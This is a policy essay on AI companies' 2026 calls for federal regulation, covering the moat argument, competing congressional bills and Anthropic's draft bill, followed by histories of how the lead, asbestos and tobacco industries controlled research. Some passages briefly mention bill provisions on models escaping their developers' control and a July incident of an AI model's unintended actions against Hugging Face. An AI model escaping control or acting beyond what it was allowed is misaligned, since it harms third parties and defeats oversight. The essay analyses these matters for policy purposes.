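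On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft law. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by mid-September Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A company that expects a law has good reason to support one publicly, because lawmakers are more likely to consult supporters about the text. OpenAI's endorsement of bills that had already passed fits this explanation well.

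It fits Congress less well. In September the Speaker of the House said AI legislation could not be rushed, and President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that wanted no federal law could probably have avoided one by keeping quiet, at least until the new Congress met.

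Public opinion gave everyone a reason to sound concerned. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the calls for binding rules continued after the election. Amodei's outline, which is stricter than anything Anthropic had proposed before, came four weeks after the vote. This timing counts against the idea that the calls were only a response to the campaign, though they could still have been meant to please the winners. The Democrats had won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and a federal law had become much more likely.

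### The moat argument

Marc Andreessen set out the investors' case in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old story from economics about Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He compared the heads of AI companies to the bootleggers, because they would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open models. David Sacks later made a similar accusation against Anthropic. The newsletter AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through the cost of compliance.

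The economics behind this are sound, because a safety team, an auditor and a committee to review their work cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one and so take a much larger share of its revenue. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SB 53 could burden "smaller upstarts" in this way if California eventually applied it to more companies, although he thought the protections might be necessary too. OpenAI made the same argument when it wanted fewer state rules, writing in its 2025 letter to Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

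AI Central adds that the companies could write the standards themselves. If legislators made the September White House accord compulsory, its signatories would comply from the first day, while a new competitor would have to build a whole department to do the same.

Many critics of the industry also distrust the warnings, but they fear too little regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. He argues that talk of extinction drew politicians' attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI was already causing. When the European Commission listed the risks of AI in 2021, it did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president repeated the companies' warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules they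 had agreed to in the United States. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge similarly describe how companies can use safety work, such as testing their own models, to steer regulators towards standards that the industry controls.

Europe's later decisions give Kayser-Bril some support, since the EU delayed its rules on present harms but not those on the most capable models. But other evidence from 2026 goes against him. OpenAI endorsed a bill to protect children from chatbots along with its bills on frontier safety, and lawmakers passed all of them in the same session. Kayser-Bril also wrote in April that the companies' warnings relied more on images from films than on facts, a claim that became much harder to maintain in July. His argument explains the voluntary pledges of 2023 better than it explains a request for binding rules, because a company that talks about the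 distant future to avoid regulation would not normally ask Congress to regulate it by December.

Trump thought the rules would ruin the companies, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Whether he or Ferguson is closer to the truth depends on whom the rules cover and what they cost.

### Who would be covered, and what they would pay

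The thresholds exclude nearly every start-up. The main duties in the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to Hendrix, those companies would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that even the draft's lighter duties applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million.

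Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test improves on SB 53 because it would include a well-funded developer that has little revenue so far.

A start-up below these thresholds avoids costs that the leaders must pay, which gives it an advantage over them. The burden is heaviest for a company that has just crossed the line. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, that would be 10% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, and less than 0.1% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The moat argument is therefore right only about a few medium-sized developers, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can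 probably also afford to comply.

The cost of delay, by contrast, grows with the business. By the rough estimate used earlier, a month's delay would cost Anthropic about $2 billion, or 12% of a quarter's revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, growing at the same speed, would lose the same 12%, or about $15 million. A waiting period also gives competitors time to catch up with the leader. So a company that wanted rules that protected it from competitors should ask for audits and paperwork, and resist waiting periods and government powers to block releases.

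OpenAI's September requests lean towards audits and monitoring, as the moat argument predicts. But Lehane also asked Congress to exempt start-ups and researchers and not to turn frontier rules into rules against open models, and these are the competitors a moat is supposed to keep out. Anthropic's waiting period fits the argument even less well, since it would hurt the leaders most.

The commercial argument is stronger when applied to rivalry among the large companies. OpenAI has already paid for expensive safeguards, so it would gain from a law that made Google, Meta and xAI pay for them too. But a developer that sincerely feared a race would want the same law, for the reason it gives when it offers to slow down alongside its rivals. The public would benefit either way if the safeguards work.

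The companies have said far less about liability, which could cost them much more. Amodei left it out of his June list, and OpenAI's plan addressed it only in that single principle.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, so a company that wanted binding rules could support an actual bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

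| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Made public | First version 23 July, summary of the revision 19 November | 3 December | Outline 19 November, draft in early December |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
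| Main requirement | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the regulator sets them |
| Recorded position of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI | None on the revision | None | None |

The SAFE AI Act would burden developers the most. It would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so OpenAI might have had to compensate Hugging Face for the July attack. It could also stop a company from fully automating its AI research. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could go further. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far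 too long.

The companies' silence about the MONITOR Act means little, since Schiff introduced it only two days before 5 December. The SAFE AI Act is almost as new. The FRONTIER Act is a fairer test because its first version had been public since July. That version covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would have licensed outside evaluators and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Seven weeks later, Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not name this bill or any other in Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said the large developers supported disclosure and outside audits. Supporting these ideas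 from the bill commits a company to less than supporting the bill itself.

Trade associations have been clearer about what they want. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, which represents large technology companies, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. The July bill still limited new state rules on audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision lets stronger state laws survive, and CCIA is still arguing for a single national standard.

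Anthropic wrote a bill of its own. It had been quietly showing a draft to lawmakers when Politico published the text on 16 October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft has better provisions on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on automated research. It is weaker in three other respects:

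- Evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any federal standard. Developers would choose and pay them, so evaluators could compete to be the least demanding.
- The Commerce Department could not stop a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge, who would give no special weight to the department's view and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer.
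- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

The department could ask for an order only if a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No incident that developers had disclosed by then came near that level, so a regulator would have to base its case on what a model might do next.

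Anthropic had a reason besides profit to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and a company singled out in this way may reasonably want protection from arbitrary orders. But this does not explain why the draft required no licence for evaluators. In June Amodei had written that private evaluators should be "authorized and inspected by the government", and the draft dropped that safeguard.

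Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have avoided similar criticism partly because no comparable draft of theirs has become public. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

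Amodei's outline of 30 November is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the October draft. Both the outline and the Act would place evaluators inside companies, let the government block unsafe models and allow limits on the pace of progress. Anthropic would therefore have little principled reason to oppose the Act, apart from the Act's liability rules and reliance on government evaluators.

The companies' public requests for regulation have already helped lawmakers who want stricter rules than the companies do. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), written in September, Schiff said he was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Less than three months later he introduced a bill that would require them to get approval for each advanced model before release. Any of the three bills that does not pass before the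 new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, and the companies can then say which ones they support.

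## Lead and asbestos: research that industry paid for and withheld

AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, and the history of leaded petrol and asbestos goods shows how long that kind of control can delay action. The makers of these products paid for much of the early research on them and sometimes decided how much of it the public could read. Many of their letters and contracts have since become public through lawsuits and archives, so researchers can compare what the companies said with what they knew.

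Some people who wrote these histories also took part in them. The lead industry targeted Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the account of leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, and the historian David Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead and asbestos. The documents they cite are therefore stronger evidence than their judgements of motive.

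### Deaths at the plants that made the additive

In 1921 Thomas Midgley and other chemists at General Motors (GM) found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. This allowed GM to build more powerful cars. GM, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive from 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that did not mention lead.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The service's head, the Surgeon General, asked DuPont's chairman about the danger. Midgley replied that the companies had seriously considered the danger, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He said nobody would be able to detect lead in the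 average street.

GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces how the companies tightened their control over the results. The September 1923 contract left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 GM gained the right to comment on every manuscript, and two months later the new Ethyl Corporation gained the right to approve them. The bureau also agreed to tell newspapers nothing during the work, and its staff avoided the word "lead" even in letters to each other. But in July 1924 one of GM's research directors told the American Medical Association that the tests would clear the product.

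By then the additive was killing the men who made it. From September 1923, at least two died at GM's site in Dayton, Ohio, and four at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, where the New York Times later uncovered more than 300 poisonings. Workers called that plant the House of the Butterflies because their colleagues snatched at insects that were not there. In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. These figures add up to 11 deaths, but Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* counts at least 17.

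The companies blamed careless workers. The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary results showing no danger to the public. Scientists at Harvard called the report inadequate, and critics objected that the bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. New York, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol.

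### The conference of May 1925

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought the companies and their critics together in Washington. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Cumming opened by saying that no federal law gave the service authority over such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, pointed out that the government already had this power over food, and he wanted Congress to extend it.

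Frank Howard of Ethyl called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save fuel and keep American industry moving. His colleagues had recently claimed that no other material would work, which was false or at least badly overstated. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car fuelled by petrol blended with 30% alcohol to an engineers' meeting and praised how cleanly the blend burned, though alcohol was expensive. Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, even mentioned at the conference that alcohols prevented knock, before explaining that the great majority of ordinary petrol still knocked.

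Henderson calculated that a person in heavy traffic might inhale half a milligram of lead a day, half the dose that one authority thought would almost certainly cause poisoning. That spring he also predicted that the harm would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in "nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, said that a factory might control its own conditions but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

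But the critics had little direct evidence about the public. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom GM had hired the year before, presented an experiment on guinea pigs that had failed because lead dust from old containers had reached the untreated animals too. Henderson thought this fairly illustrated what would happen wherever people used the additive. Most public health officials there still considered it unfair to ban a useful product without proof of harm. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said city health statistics gave no reason to stop its sale.

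Ethyl suspended sales while seven scientists investigated leaded petrol. Over seven months they examined 252 men, of whom 134 drove or serviced vehicles that used it. In January 1926 they reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at that time.

A study of 134 exposed men could have missed a serious risk. Suppose leaded petrol visibly poisoned one exposed man in a hundred during the study period. The chance of finding no case among the 134 would be 0.99^134, or 26%. If it poisoned one in a thousand, the chance of finding none would be 87%, yet the same rate across the US population would have meant more than 100,000 victims.

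The seven scientists understood this limitation. They warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for continued government research. The Public Health Service never did that research. Kehoe argued that the industry should pay for further studies instead, and sales resumed in 1926.

The industry had also secretly influenced professional opinion. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that supported the claim of "complete safety". He was then a paid consultant to Ethyl and, according to Rosner (2026), sat on the journal's editorial committee. In private he agreed with a government scientist that lead did not belong in the human body, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

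### The Kehoe rule

Kehoe had promised the conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone showed that it was an "actual hazard". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard so useful a product on the basis of opinion. The historian Alan Loeb later used the name "Kehoe rule" for the principle that a product stays on sale until someone proves that it causes harm. A doctor who had treated the Bayway survivors proposed instead that Ethyl withhold the product until someone proved it safe.

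*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on Loeb's work to explain why the rule suited Ethyl whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. Ethyl had been right to sell it if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, the company kept its profits until the proof arrived while the public suffered the damage. Nobody could enforce the promise, and the companies could always say the proof was not good enough.

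Under such a rule, the length of the delay depends on who looks for proof. GM, DuPont and Ethyl gave $130,000 to set up the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and chose Kehoe to direct it. The university paid him one dollar a year, and the industry paid the rest of his salary. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe wrote that his laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and GM carried out or paid for all the studies of tetraethyl lead for about 40 years.

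Kehoe found lead in workers who never handled the additive and later in farmers from a remote Mexican village. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the body and harmless at those levels. He could reach this conclusion without falsifying anything, because the villagers' food and utensils also contained lead. He was comparing contaminated people with somewhat more contaminated people, which could not show what contamination did to either group.

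He also counted only obvious illness as poisoning. He told the Senate in 1966 that lead poisoning did not occur in young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead in 100 grams of blood. A doctor looking for convulsions and paralysis will not notice that a child has lost a few points of intelligence. In most fields a rival laboratory would eventually have corrected such mistakes, but for decades hardly anyone else studied lead poisoning.

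Officials relied on the same small body of work. In 1930 a British government committee took advice from Kehoe and Cumming before approving leaded petrol. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl's petrol, which it declared "entirely safe" for the public.

### Patterson's measurements and Needleman's children

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He had worked out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in rocks and meteorites, and had found that lead from the air and equipment kept contaminating his samples. He learned to keep it out and then asked where it came from. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. City air contained more than 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, about 2,000 times the natural level of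 roughly 0.0005 micrograms.

These figures refuted Kehoe's argument that common levels of lead were natural, but they did not show that anyone was ill. Patterson inferred that such large amounts must do some harm. Caltech quotes him as writing that the average American suffered "severe chronic lead insult".

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and recommended that the journal print it so that others could demolish it. Patterson said that after it was published, visitors from Ethyl tried to "buy me out" with research money. Needleman and Gee report that the Public Health Service then let a long-standing contract with him lapse, the American Petroleum Institute ended another, and members of his university's board asked for his dismissal. The timing suggests retaliation, though the account of the visit comes from Patterson himself.

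Federal money for research on children and lead became available in the early 1970s, and Needleman used some of it to look for the subtle harm that Kehoe's definition left out. Because blood mainly shows recent exposure while teeth store lead for years, he and his colleagues collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels* (1979) compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. The testers did not know which group a child was in. After adjustment for differences such as the parents' education and the mother's intelligence, the high-lead children scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test. Teachers also reported more distraction and disorder among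 children with more lead in their teeth.

The IQ difference that the industry called small has a large effect across a country, even though it is small for one child. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70 and have severe difficulties, and another 2.3% score above 130 and are exceptionally gifted. If the average falls by five points, the first group about doubles to 4.8% and the second shrinks to 1%.

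In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Both had worked as experts for the companies in a lawsuit over lead waste, opposite Needleman. Some of their criticisms had merit, since the paper had inaccurately described how the children were selected. But a University of Pittsburgh hearing board cleared Needleman of misconduct in 1992, and a later federal review found errors but no misconduct.

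Other studies soon made the dispute over his paper much less important. In 2005 a combined analysis of seven groups of children linked a loss of about six IQ points to a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre. Kehoe had considered far higher levels safe.

### How leaded petrol ended

GM sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would comply with the new Clean Air Act by fitting cars with catalytic converters, which remove pollutants from exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum inside the converters, so GM, which had helped create leaded petrol, now needed unleaded petrol for its cars.

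In December 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol, this time to protect health. Ethyl, DuPont and others sued. During that year's oil crisis, the industry ran a newspaper advertisement claiming that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day. The EPA estimated 30,000. A court first struck down the rule, but in 1976 the judges upheld it on appeal and wrote that action under the Clean Air Act should come before harm occurs. The Supreme Court let their decision stand.

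Needleman later recalled a dinner at which a DuPont scientist told him that the company had not developed a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off, so $100 million of research would not pay for itself. Needleman concluded that the whole scientific debate had been a "shadow play". This account relies on one man's memory of a dinner with a good deal of wine, but it is consistent with the companies' behaviour in court.

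The EPA removed nearly all the remaining lead from US petrol by 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, though many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000, as the use of leaded petrol declined. According to figures that Needleman and Gee cite, the fall raised average IQ by five to six points, a gain worth $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's births. Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure, largely from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points.

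Lead paint had poisoned children even earlier. An Australian doctor noticed in 1892 that children were falling ill after swallowing paint flakes from verandas, and in 1914 US doctors reported that a child had died from chewing paint. According to *Round and Round It Goes*, nine countries and Queensland had decided to ban or restrict lead paint by 1934, mostly to protect painters. The United States restricted it in federally supported housing in 1971 and banned it from household paint in 1978.

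### Asbestos before the war

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that does not burn. Manufacturers used it to insulate boilers and to make fireproof cloth, brake linings and building materials. Inhaling the fibres can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is otherwise very rare.

The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. The following year a London doctor examined an asbestos worker who said that the nine others in his workroom had all died at around age 30. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that nobody checked his story. By 1918 some North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

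In 1928 and 1929 Edward Merewether, a doctor in the British factory inspectorate, and Charles Price, an engineer there, examined 363 people who worked with asbestos. They reported in 1930 that about a quarter had asbestosis. None of those with less than four years in the job had it, compared with 66% of those with 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the survey did not include people who had already left through illness.

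Parliament responded relatively quickly. In 1931, Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out insulation installers, who often breathed more dust. Inspectors brought two prosecutions over the next 37 years.

### The letters of 1935 and the mice at Saranac

American companies knew about the British findings. In September 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, whether the magazine could print something about asbestosis. It had never done so because the companies did not want it to. Simpson sent the request to Vandiver Brown, the chief lawyer of Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company, and wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that asbestosis should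 receive "the minimum of publicity".

The letters remained in company files until lawyers for sick workers obtained them in the 1970s. Paul Brodeur describes them in *Outrageous Misconduct* (1985). A South Carolina judge who read them in 1978 ordered a new trial in one worker's case because they showed a deliberate effort to play down the danger. Doctors could read about asbestosis in medical journals, so the letters do not prove that the companies hid its existence from them, but workers were the least likely to learn about it.

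In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor, X-rayed 708 of the company's workers in Canada and found only four with healthy lungs. He advised the company not to tell men with early asbestosis about their disease as long as they could still work, so that they could live in peace and the company could benefit from their experience.

The clearest case of withheld research began in 1936, when Johns-Manville, Raybestos-Manhattan and several other companies paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York State to study asbestos dust in animals. Under the agreement, the companies owned the results and would decide whether and how to publish them. By 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, had found lung cancer in nine of 11 mice that had breathed long asbestos fibres. David Lilienfeld describes the case in *The Silence* (1991).

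Gardner knew that 11 mice were too few to settle the matter. He asked a federal cancer programme for money to repeat the experiment with better controls, but did not get it. He died in 1946. The companies then had the references to cancer and tumours removed from the report before it was published in 1951.

Doctors had been reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers since the mid-1930s, and Germany had made it a disease that qualified for compensation in 1943. A single small animal experiment that supported those reports would not have justified a ban, but it would have given independent scientists a strong reason to investigate. By removing the result, the companies made the question look less urgent than it was.

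In 1953 the British asbestos firm Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers in Rochdale. Doll found that those with at least 20 years of exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to stop publication, but Doll published the study in 1955.

Companies could still influence medical opinion less visibly. In 1977 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, printed an unsigned commentary that called normal use of cosmetic talc safe, although talc can contain asbestos. Rosner and colleagues showed that its author was a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson, and the journal retracted the commentary in 2026.

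### From Selikoff to the 2024 rule

Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, worked outside the companies' control by using a trade union's records after an asbestos manufacturer refused him access to its own. He studied insulation workers, whom most earlier research had missed. Of 392 men who had started the work at least 20 years before, 339 had signs of asbestosis. Deaths from lung cancer were about seven times the expected number, and several men had mesothelioma. Selikoff published these findings in 1964. An industry representative called him a "disturbing sore thumb". In 1960, South African researchers had already linked 45 of 47 mesothelioma cases to asbestos, including some in people who had only played on mine dumps as children.

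After 1964, few experts doubted that asbestos caused cancer. US regulators limited workplace asbestos dust in the early 1970s, and sick workers began to win lawsuits against manufacturers. Johns-Manville was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims. One of its former managers later wrote that research, warnings and dust control would have saved lives and probably the company.

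In July 1989 the EPA issued a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products. It expected the rule to prevent 148 to 202 deaths and cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers challenged the rule, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, leaving only bans on new uses and a few old products. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy, and they ruled that it had not properly considered alternatives to a ban.

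US consumption kept falling without the ban. It fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to well under a tenth of that by 1989, because liability and workplace rules had made asbestos expensive to sell. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type that Americans still imported. Some chlorine plants have up to 12 years to replace it. Industry groups went to court again, and in June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the rule. Within weeks it reversed itself and promised to defend the ban, which remained in force that summer while the case continued.

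Britain and the European Union adopted complete bans on asbestos in 1999. Canada, a major producer, challenged France's ban at the World Trade Organization and lost.

Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in Europe over about 35 years. According to a Dutch estimate, the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

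### How much of the delay the companies caused

| Hazard and country | First credible warning | Weak or failed rule | Effective rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | 1922, Clark's letter | 1926, a voluntary limit on the amount of additive | 1973, upheld in 1976 | 51 to 54 years |
| Lead paint, US | 1914, a child's death | 1971, federally supported housing only | 1978 | 64 years |
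| Asbestos, Britain | 1898, Deane's report | 1931, few prosecutions | 1999 | 101 years |
| Asbestos, US | 1918, insurers' refusals | 1989, mostly overturned in 1991 | Early 1970s for workplaces, 2024 for chrysotile | More than 50 years, then 106 |

The companies caused only part of this. Asbestos cancers usually appear 20 to 40 years after first exposure. By the time doctors can count the deaths from old conditions, factories have become cleaner and managers can say that the danger has passed. Smoking also made it harder to attribute lung cancer to asbestos, especially as the two risks multiply. Smoking alone raised the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and asbestos alone fivefold, but together they raised it more than fiftyfold.

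Both products were also very useful. Scientific American's *Asbestos Revisited* (1997) argues that the asbestos problem would not have grown so bad if people had not thought so highly of the material. Asbestos helped protect theatres and ships from fire. In the Second World War, navies needed it for their ships, and air forces needed leaded fuel for their aircraft.

Wartime demand could mislead independent researchers too. In a survey for the US Navy published in 1946, Walter Fleischer and colleagues found only three cases of asbestosis among 1,074 shipyard insulation workers and concluded that the trade was fairly safe. But about 95% of the men had done the work for less than ten years, and all three with asbestosis had done it for more than 20.

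Weak regulators also contributed. Cumming could not have banned leaded petrol in 1925 even if he had wanted to, and British inspectors barely used the powers they had. Workers whose jobs depended on asbestos did not always welcome tighter controls.

The effect of the companies' influence is easier to judge for lead. The scientists of 1926 had asked for the long-term government research that might have exposed the danger, and IQ tests existed by then. In 1943 Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord reported lasting problems in children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning. Independent laboratories might therefore have found evidence of subtler harm by the 1940s or 1950s. Without Patterson's clean methods, their evidence might not have been conclusive, but it seems reasonable to blame the industry's control of research for a delay of 20 years or more.

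West Germany cut the maximum lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, with no significant cost to its economy. Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, planned a slower reduction, postponed it and did not decide on 0.15 until 1981, although its government had similar scientific advice. The factory is an obvious reason for British ministers to have hesitated, though the two countries also differed in other ways.

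Withheld evidence explains less of the delay for asbestos. The companies' secrecy probably delayed a warning about cancer by years, and an earlier warning could have protected the wartime generation of shipyard workers. But Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 35 years after Selikoff's 1964 study. Its government had the evidence during those years, and much of the argument was over whether people could use asbestos safely if they kept the dust low enough. Britain set a dust limit in 1969 without taking cancer into account, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis under it.

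## Tobacco: disputing the evidence and shaping the law

Ethyl delayed the case against leaded petrol by paying for nearly all the research. Cigarette makers could not do this, because independent scientists published the main evidence against cigarettes in leading medical journals. The companies instead disputed the evidence and influenced the laws that Congress and the states passed in response.

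### The studies of 1950

Lung cancer killed 612 people in England and Wales in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Different doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, car exhaust, tarred roads and cigarettes. German researchers had linked the disease to smoking in 1939 and 1943, but, as *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* recounts, English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war.

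A case-control study compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not, and asks both groups about their past. For theirs, Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, had hospital social workers interview 709 lung cancer patients in London, along with 709 patients of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer. Among the men, the results were as follows:

| Cigarettes a day, or equivalent | Men with lung cancer | Men without cancer | Odds of lung cancer relative to non-smokers |
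|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 33 | 55 | 8 |
| 5 to 14 | 250 | 293 | 12 |
| 15 to 24 | 196 | 190 | 14 |
| 25 to 49 | 136 | 71 | 26 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 33 |

The last column, calculated from their counts, is each row's ratio of patients to controls divided by the same ratio for non-smokers. The exact values are uncertain because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, but the odds rise at every step, which is hard to attribute to chance.

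Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had found much the same in the United States a few months earlier. Among 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Among other hospital patients of similar age, the figures were 14.6% and 19.1%. Graham gave up smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

There were still honest reasons for doubt. The British Medical Journal's editorial in the same issue, *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), took the findings very seriously but noted that no experiment had shown that burning tobacco produces carcinogens. Unexpectedly, the lung cancer patients had also inhaled slightly less often than the others.

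### The meeting at the Plaza Hotel

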